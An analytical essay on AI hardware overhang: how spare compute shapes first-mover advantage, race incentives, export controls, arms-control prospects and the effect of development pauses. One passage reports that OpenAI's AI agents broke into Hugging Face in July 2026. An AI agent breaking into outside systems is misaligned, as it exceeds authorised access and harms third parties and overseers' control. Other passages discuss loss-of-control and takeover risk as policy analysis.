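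Early leaders lose this advantage if performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can no longer improve them much. Even then, early leaders may keep their position, for instance by building the AI into products that customers find hard to leave. They could also run more copies than anyone else and use them for defence, such as finding security flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this defence would work in every field, because in areas such as biotechnology even a better AI might not find a cure for a disease that a slightly weaker one had helped to create.

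McAleese's argument partly depends on nobody being far ahead. He suggests that if a large, careful project succeeded first, its AI might prevent later ones from causing harm. In that case, small teams with cheap machines would be dangerous mainly if they succeeded first, or before the leader could respond.

### Who owns the machines?

In 2026, a few companies own enough computing power to gain enormously from an overhang, but no company has most of it. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in one AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

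The difference between countries is larger. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips and should reach 141,000 in early 2028 (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*, 2026). In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If one copy of the program needed 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain, Horinger could run at most 160,000 copies and Colossus 2 about 2.3 million.

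A Chinese project could still be ahead for a while if it found the program first. If the number of copies at each site started in proportion to the site's size and grew at the same rate, the fourteenfold difference would equal 3.8 doublings. A lead of four months would make up for that if the copies doubled every month, but the lead would have to be almost four years if they doubled every year. Being first therefore matters more, relative to owning more machines, when growth is fast. Once both sites are full, the larger one is ahead regardless of which started first.

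Huawei's production won't close this gap soon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to their processors, and according to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026. This should fall to 11 times in 2028, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying these figures puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The gap between American and Chinese AI developers is smaller, because Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips, some of them in data centres abroad.

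### How easily could a rival catch up?

A rival with enough machines would still need the program. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. New methods now spread mostly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. A simple method of the kind Byrnes expects would be especially hard to keep secret, because one person could remember it and explain it to a new employer.

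Bostrom thought that even a rival watching the leader closely might take months to change its approach. A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* asked why the rival couldn't just run the stolen code. Another replied that the rival might take time to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might be written for different machines. Both delays seem possible, but an overhang of standard chips would shorten the delay from adapting the code.

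A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

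Distillation works only if the rival can collect the stronger program's answers. A leader can prevent this by keeping the program for its own research, but it then gives up the income from selling access. Distillation may also be less useful against a new kind of AI. The program's outputs needn't reveal how it learned, so an imitation trained on them might not keep learning in the same way.

Who benefits from an overhang depends on how hard the program is to obtain and on who has the machines:

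| | Program is hard to copy or rediscover | Program is easy to copy or rediscover |
|---|---|---|
| A few owners have most of the machines | The first project gains most, if it is one of these owners or can rent from them | The largest owners gain most, even if somebody else was first |
| Many groups have enough machines | The first project gains most, but only until the secret gets out | Power spreads widely, and dangerous abilities spread with it |

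In an email that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that if a takeoff was fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had an overwhelming amount of hardware. Openness could concentrate power because it would spread the easily copied program but not the hardware.

The present situation is closest to the top row of the table. The largest developers have far more machines than anyone else, and they have been catching up with each other quickly. If the first program ran on ten chips, the situation would be closer to the bottom row, because thousands of groups can afford ten chips. If it needed a hundred thousand, most of those groups would have to wait for it to become more efficient, and the large developers would have it to themselves for longer.

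### What happens when the leader needs more chips?

Using up the spare machines also changes who has power over the leader. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) classifies intelligence explosions by what AI has to improve. If better software is enough, the owners of existing chips and the best algorithms are in control. Such an explosion would most likely happen in the United States and could concentrate power in one country or even one company. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model.

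If progress also requires better chip designs, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence, because the leader can't produce the chips without them. Each round of improvement then takes many months. If progress requires many more chips as well, it depends on new factories, mines and power stations, which take years to build. China and the Gulf states would then matter more because they can expand their industry quickly, and influence would be more widely distributed.

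An overhang lets the leader advance through better software alone for longer, because it has less need for new chips. An intelligence explosion driven only by software would concentrate power the most, but Forethought considers it only about 50% likely that better software alone would keep progress accelerating, compared with 75% if chip designs improve too and 90% if AI also automates chip production. These estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

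In what Forethought calls the "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then slows down until better chips and new factories arrive. A rival six months behind could reach the same level while the leader waited. If the doubling time rose from one month to two years, the advantage from a six-month lead would shrink from a factor of 64 to 1.2, unless the leader had already secured the supply of new chips or found a way to stop the rival.

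## Why might an overhang lead to an arms race?

A large prize for coming first gives every project a reason to hurry. The competition becomes an arms race when each side also speeds up because it fears the other will win.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two governments that can either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a government expects its rival to race, pausing alone would give up its chance of winning without removing the danger. It will therefore race unless it hardly cares who wins or thinks a second racer would make catastrophe much more likely. The paper argues that self-interest could still lead both governments to a moratorium if they regard an uncontrolled AI as worse than domination by the other side.

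Racing also leaves less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more capable one replaces it.

Spare hardware makes the choice between speed and safety harder. Shulman and Armstrong noted that if developers used the hardware to run AI systems very fast or in enormous numbers, people could no longer supervise the work in detail. The winner would get most of the benefits of going ahead, while an accident could harm everyone.

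### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

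The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e = 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, even a weak team can win by taking fewer precautions.

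For example, two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 might both start at a safety level of 0.8, with neither knowing any team's capability, including its own. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.8 more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by 0.008. The drop also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore benefits from reducing safety, and the other team has the same incentive. Both keep doing so until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

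The result is a 50% chance of disaster. Each team has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 each if both had chosen complete safety. With n teams, the safety level they settle on is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes just enough risk to stop the second team from undercutting it. If the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities.

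| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More enmity always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against several others. For example, when μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

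Armstrong and colleagues stress the surprising result that knowledge can be dangerous. Complete ignorance is always safest in their model, but knowing rivals' capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own, as the table shows at an enmity of 0.5.

### What would an overhang change?

The model doesn't treat hardware separately, so any application to an overhang is an inference. An overhang might raise the prize for winning, which Armstrong and colleagues fold into enmity by scaling success to 1 and disaster to 0. Before that scaling, enmity is:

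e = (own success − rival's success) / (own success − disaster)

If a team values a disaster at 0, a rival's success at 8 and its own success at 10, e is 0.2. If spare machines raise the value of winning to 40 and leave the loser no better off, e rises to 0.8. For two teams with μ = 1 and known capabilities, this raises the chance of disaster from 19% to 59%. The increase would be smaller if the loser shared in the gains, or if the winner's advantage lasted only until its rivals had put their own spare machines to use.

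If hardware is plentiful, insight into how to build AI software might matter more than the size of a team's data centres. This could make the race safer or more dangerous. If only one team has the insight, it may be far enough ahead to take every precaution. If several teams have it and all own enough machines, their lead over one another depends mostly on how much testing they skip. A month of testing adds little to a ten-year research project, but a rival with a finished program might need only a few days of that month to copy it onto spare machines.

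Cheap hardware might also let more teams compete, which was McAleese's worry about an overhang. It could also hide how capable those teams are, because a team wouldn't need to build anything visible before running its program. In this model, secrecy often makes the race safer, but later models give conflicting results on this.

### Do later models agree?

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. The chance that the state with the higher score wins is:

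1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's chance of winning is 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and over 99% when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the decisiveness of the race, m, is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because the benefit of discovering that one state is far ahead outweighs the danger of discovering that the two are close.

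In an overhang, decisiveness probably rises when the breakthrough comes. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low while researchers are searching among many ideas for one that works, and high when the way forward is clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates were good enough for the US to forecast when it would have a bomb, and by 1944 it was spending 0.4% of its GDP on the Manhattan Project. Teams searching for a missing AI insight should likewise have little reason to cut safety. The dangerous period would start once several teams knew the insight and only had to scale it up.

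It is less clear how a team that is behind would behave. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing team isn't very capable, the trailing team won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. A simple game can't show what a government would do, but this result is a reason to doubt that teams that fall behind will simply withdraw.

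In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result by letting two firms change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

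If the risk of disaster is constant, both firms do better by keeping to the safe pace when the yearly risk exceeds the extra yearly profit growth from racing. For example, if racing adds 10 percentage points to growth, a risk above about 10% a year is enough to make restraint the better choice. For restraint to hold, the firms must recognise the danger, and each must notice when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that breaks the pace can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An overhang would make this delay more valuable to the firm, which could put all its spare machines to use before anyone noticed.

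Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition for the prize speeds up AI developers. In the model, three developers get through takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. The developers race because they want the prize and because each bears only part of the risk it creates. Removing the contest for the prize first, before the second cause, closes more than 90% of the gap between the 75% and 4% risks. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

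These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that developers choose the assumed amount of research, which means any other motive for hurrying would be counted as part of the contest. The fit also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, which a large overhang might well produce. If the contest keeps its original strength in those cases, developers race even faster.

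Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. This is consistent with the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice*, because rivals can use a published method, whereas they learn only where they stand from a published capability.

### Can anyone race for a surprise?

All these models assume the teams know they are in a race. In the usual story of an overhang, the breakthrough surprises almost everyone, so nobody can race for it in advance. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, made a similar point about governments. It expected them to take over advanced AI research in most scenarios, but one exception was a sudden leap in AI before anyone realised what was coming.

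A race could begin after a rival makes the first breakthrough. The US government gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the launch led President Eisenhower to change his policy, and the first American satellite followed four months later. The US could respond so quickly because it already had a programme. With a hardware overhang, rivals might also respond quickly, because they would already have the hardware and would need only the software.

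Even four months could be too slow, because the leader in the earlier example doubled its copies every week and filled its spare machines in ten weeks. If the leader kept quiet, its rivals might not respond during that time. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and it never set off a race because it kept them secret. A project that wanted to avoid a race would have the same reason to hide its breakthrough, though thousands of working copies might be harder to hide than six bombs.

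Someone who thinks an overhang would cause a race can reply that, to start racing, governments need only believe that a breakthrough might come and that a rival could get it first. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, although Germany never came close to building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying later that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

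The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is an even better example of a race based on a false belief. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the US, which had 40 missiles, discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4. The US kept building anyway, and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

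A false belief in an AI overhang could last longer than the false belief in a Soviet missile lead did. The US could eventually count Soviet missiles, but nobody can measure how much computing power an unwritten program needs. A government that believed its rival was close to the missing insight might never see evidence strong enough to change its mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of falling behind could make officials accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

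The mere belief that a breakthrough could come explains some kinds of racing better than others. A government that fears an unknown breakthrough can pay for more research and keep the results secret, but it can't cut the safety testing of a program that doesn't exist. The surest way to prepare is to own as many machines as possible when the breakthrough comes, so the race may be for hardware. Such a race would also enlarge the overhang, since the program could use every extra data centre if the breakthrough came late.

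The large purchases of chips in 2026 aren't good evidence of this kind of preparation, because companies can use the chips to train and run today's models and would want them even if they didn't expect an overhang. The purchases still add to the stock of chips, whatever the buyers' motives.

### Could rivals agree not to race?

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, considered whether the history of nuclear weapons is a good guide to controlling AI, and examined how software as intelligent as a person differs from those weapons. Some writers had called for regulation to slow AI development, because an intelligence explosion might leave people no time to deliberate about it or supervise it. Others expected competition between countries to defeat such rules, and pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

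Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong argued that countries have more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence limits the harm that one more nuclear power can do, but an intelligence explosion in any country could expose all the others to an accident or to domination by the winner.

A treaty on AI would also be harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large, specialised equipment. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to monitor both throughout a country's territory. Sanctions might also come too late, because a country that secretly broke the treaty could become powerful enough to withstand them.

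An overhang would add to the difficulty, though this is again an inference. Inspectors can easily find a giant data centre, but if it already has ordinary work to do, they would need to know which programs it was running. If the program they were looking for needed only ten chips, they would have to find those chips. Governments may not accept the effort this would take. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that countries are probably less willing to accept costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security has been a fairly low priority, but predicts that this will change if the risks become more pressing.

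A leader gains less from being watched when the first-mover advantage is larger. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about security policy, proposes that the US and China warn each other about major advances in AI, but accepts that this would work only if neither expects a small lead to bring a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected one would have no incentive to take part. It might instead compensate the other side for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the country behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports that this work found the leader has a reason to offer such a deal if the two aren't too close. An overhang could make the other country's promise hard to trust, because that country would still have all the hardware it needed to start again.

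The agreements of 2026 are modest by comparison. Before President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September, the Arms Control Association called on them in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* to begin talks about AI in nuclear weapons systems. After the summit, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

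None of these reported commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or how many chips it may own. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, doesn't limit these either. It commits the companies to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't restrict how fast they develop AI.

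### Would chip controls still work?

The US has meanwhile been trying to limit China's access to hardware, though not consistently. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, made some exports easier with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its default had been to refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but it agreed to consider each case separately.

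The United States has also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions.

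Chinese developers expect the new rule to slow them down. People familiar with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, told The Business Times that losing all its overseas computing power could reduce its major releases from one every six months to one a year or fewer (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Better defences against distillation had already delayed the model.

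These are forecasts from unnamed sources, but they suggest that computing power seriously limits the models these companies build. If Moonshot had far more computing power than it needed, losing the overseas machines would hardly matter. Because the race depends so heavily on chips, chip controls can slow it. But software can make up for part of the loss. Z.AI says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, with 750 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings), match models about three to four times as large.

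With a hardware overhang, the same controls would have much less effect, because they mainly restrict the supply of new chips and the program would run on chips that people had already bought. If a control and its enforcement took away 90% of a developer's machines, a developer that could previously run two copies could no longer run even one at full speed. A developer with an overhang ratio of 1,024 could still run about 100 copies, which could start making the program more efficient. If efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year, the rate that Tadepalli cites for running today's models, the developer would be able to run 1,024 copies again in about two years without buying any chips.

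Governments also find it harder to take machines away than to stop a sale. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that when the Commerce Department announced it would enforce licence requirements for Chinese companies' operations outside China, it didn't require data centres to stop using the chips they already had or servicing the equipment. Rented machines are easier to cut off, since the owner can end the contract. The US therefore has more influence over a Chinese company's computing in Malaysia than over Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia.

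Sellers of computing power would lose influence too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* shows that a supplier with enough market power can use its prices to affect how much care its customers take. That works only while customers need to buy more. If they already have the machines to run the program once it exists, a supplier can slow the growth in the number of copies, but it can't prevent the first ones from running.

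## Should AI development continue quickly to avoid an overhang?

Some people who worry about AI have argued for developing it quickly, because delay would enlarge the overhang. If developers already use about as much computing power as they can get for each new model, AI can improve only as fast as they add chips or find better algorithms, which gives people some time to adjust to each step. If governments stopped AI development for several years while chips kept improving, developers could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended, and several years of progress might arrive in a few months.

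In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg suggested trying to remove the software limits sooner, because he considered a late breakthrough more dangerous than an early one. He expected removing them to be very hard, since somebody would already have done it if it were easy. He also suggested speeding up brain emulation, in the hope that it would arrive while hardware was still the main constraint.

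The best-known argument for moving quickly comes from OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Many people at the company thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow. They expected an early AGI to make coordination easier and to leave less of a "compute overhang", which would make a slow takeoff more likely. But OpenAI also expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects might have to limit how fast their training compute grew.

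The post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it may be worth giving up some of the earlier time to get more of the later. According to the post, a moratorium on large training runs could create an overhang, as could sudden advances in chips or sudden increases in the money available for them. The post concedes that other safety gains could outweigh those from a slow takeoff.

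OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now talks about slowing down. In July 2026 the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused its own training. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," Altman said afterwards, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. This is compatible with the 2023 reasoning, which was that hurrying early would leave more time during takeoff. If AI's growing help with research means that takeoff has begun, then by that reasoning OpenAI should slow down now.

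### How large a jump would a pause cause?

Suppose governments ban large training runs for five years while the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years. When the ban ends, the same budget buys about 5.7 times (2^(5/2)) as much computing power. Without a ban, the training compute of the largest models would grow about fivefold a year at the recent pace, or 3,125-fold in five years. The jump at the end of the ban would therefore equal about 13 months of ordinary growth, and the largest new model would have about 1/550 of the training compute it would have had without the ban.

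Ordinary growth may not stay that fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want returns before they spend more. If training compute only doubled each year, a 5.7-fold jump would equal two and a half years of growth.

A bigger uncertainty is whether chip purchases and algorithm research would continue during the ban. Companies could still sell access to their existing models, so they would have good reason to keep buying chips. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 390 times larger after five years. Researchers could also keep improving algorithms on small models. If they made training three times more efficient each year, it would be 243 times more efficient after five years.

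The table multiplies the available computing power by the gain in software efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency improves threefold, ordinary progress on this measure is 15-fold a year, and a 5.7-fold jump equals only eight months of it.

| What happens during a five-year ban | Jump when the ban ends | Ordinary progress this equals |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and software both stop improving, and budgets stay the same | None | None |
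| Chip production stays at its 2026 level, and software stops improving | 4-fold | 6 months |
| Chips get cheaper, budgets stay the same, and software stops improving | 5.7-fold | 8 months |
| The stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, and software stops improving | 390-fold | 2 years 2 months |
| Chip production stays at its 2026 level, and software research continues | 970-fold | 2 years 6 months |
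| Chips get cheaper, budgets stay the same, and software research continues | 1,400-fold | 2 years 8 months |
| The stock of chips keeps growing, and software research continues | 95,000-fold | 4 years 3 months |

A limit on chip production therefore helps a great deal if software research also stops, but much less if it continues. The figure in the last row is probably too high, because yearly spending on chips would have to rise more than fiftyfold and researchers would struggle to find improvements whose benefits appear only in large models. But if a ban stopped only the largest training runs, two years of progress could plausibly arrive almost at once when it ended.

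Even in the last row, AI after the ban is no more capable than it would have been without it. But safety researchers and the public would have less time to get used to each new level of ability. Governments could reduce this problem by lifting the ban in stages. If they doubled the permitted size of training runs every six months, developers would take 15 months to use up a 5.7-fold increase, slightly longer than at the pace before the ban.

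The effect is different for a program that depends on an idea no one has had yet. If a ban on all AI research delayed the idea by five years while chips got cheaper, an overhang ratio of 1,024 would rise to about 5,800. A ban on large training runs might not delay the idea at all, because a method like the one Byrnes expects would need only about ten chips.

### Do other technologies catch up after a pause?

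In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases where an outside cause, such as a law or a war, stopped progress in a technology while its most important input kept improving. If overhang is common, progress after such a pause should be unusually fast until it returns to the old trend. He examined several hundred graphs from a database of 135 entries, mostly on cost and production, and from 21 case studies of technological progress. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later legalised.

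The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. Engineers then developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They didn't quite reach the pre-war trend before they stalled again. Heninger points out that the record had little economic or military value. If it had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

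Fibre-optic cables fit the expected curve better, with a pause followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. But the pause had a technical cause. Moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth required three changes that worked only in combination, so this transition took longer than the others and brought faster growth when it came. Cables are therefore a poor precedent for a ban, though a rather good one for the original overhang argument, in which several ideas can be useless until researchers find the last one.

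Other candidates were weaker. Heninger couldn't find the cost of making alcohol before and after Prohibition in the United States, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price. Participants in a LessWrong discussion of the study considered naval tonnage. The US Navy may have shown something similar between the world wars, but those of the other great powers didn't, and the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

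Heninger offers several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. The US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Some of those guidelines have since been loosened, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974. Investors and skilled workers also leave a banned field, and the workers can take years to return. Finally, a ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs, so the inputs may improve more slowly. This is more likely with AI than it was with record-breaking cars, because AI developers are among the biggest customers for advanced chips, while the cars used almost none of the world's jet engines.

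Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one after a pause. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology, while AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record supports the objection, because cars needed better engines and speeds jumped once those were available. Heninger also doesn't report how many of the pauses he looked at had outside causes. If there were only a few, one partial case of catch-up isn't strong evidence that catch-up is rare.

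His point about demand depends on the kind of ban. A ban on all AI would remove much of the market for advanced chips, but a ban only on training larger models would leave most of that market in place, since people would still pay to use existing models.

### Would going faster make AI safer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, reject the argument for continuing quickly to avoid an overhang. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that even an AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might be intelligent enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand AI systems thinking thousands of times faster than people. They think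 there is plenty of room for such gains, because a data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. They also mention that the machines used for training are left over when it ends.

Keeping AI software close to the limits of hardware removes one cause of a sudden jump, but a software intelligence explosion or a sudden increase in the number of AI copies could still follow.

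Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that gradual progress would help much, even if faster development could guarantee it. Nobody knows how to make trained AI systems reliably care about what their designers want, and encountering more capable systems sooner doesn't solve that problem. Some of the research has to be done in sequence, and a faster schedule leaves less time for it.

The best reply is that researchers need capable models to study. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time was like learning human psychology from bacteria. But he considers 2026 models an excellent source of evidence, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce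 the risk. If he is right, the need to study capable models, which was a good reason for speed in 2023, is now a reason to slow down.

The case for a pause depends partly on whether safety research during the pause would reduce risk by more than the jump afterwards would add. McAleese guessed in 2022 that each year of safety research would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. He started from a risk of 50% and supposed that the problem would take about 50 years to solve. On those numbers, a five-year pause does more harm than good only if the jump adds more than five percentage points of risk, leaving aside other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. The estimate is very rough, but anyone who opposes a pause because of overhang needs some estimate of this kind that includes the benefit of the delay.

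Yudkowsky and Soares call Altman's use of the argument an excuse, because he went on to build far more computing hardware. This criticism is only partly fair. Developers have been filling new data centres about as fast as they open, so the extra hardware adds to the overhang only for a program that depends on an undiscovered method.

### Could governments slow hardware instead?

Another way to limit an overhang is to slow the growth of computing power. Sandberg's 2010 post mentions "deliberate slowing of Moore's law" as a possible precaution. If computing power doubled every four years instead of every two, a 20-year delay in the software would give an overhang ratio of 32 instead of 1,024.

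Sandberg thought slowing Moore's law would be very hard to arrange, and asked who would even want to do it. The policy would immediately hurt everyone who uses a computer, and would help only if somebody eventually found the missing idea.

Limiting hardware has become easier in some ways since 2010. AI chips are now a separate product that few companies can make, so governments could limit them without holding back phones and laptops. But the chip controls of 2026 restrict who can buy the chips, not how many the industry makes. A limit on production would need the support of the United States, the countries that supply its chip industry, and probably China, which is building its own chip industry. It would also leave millions of existing chips in use.

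Slower hardware might also delay the software, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. If the delay grew from 20 years to 30, the ratio would be about 180. That is still much smaller than 1,024, but more than five times the 32 that the simple calculation gives.

### How much overhang would the 2026 proposals create?

The leading proposals of 2026 would slow AI development without stopping it. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison (2026), 1,324 people had signed by 2 August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*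 that the tools would be for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signers weren't asking for a change of pace yet, and developing the tools without slowing AI creates no overhang.

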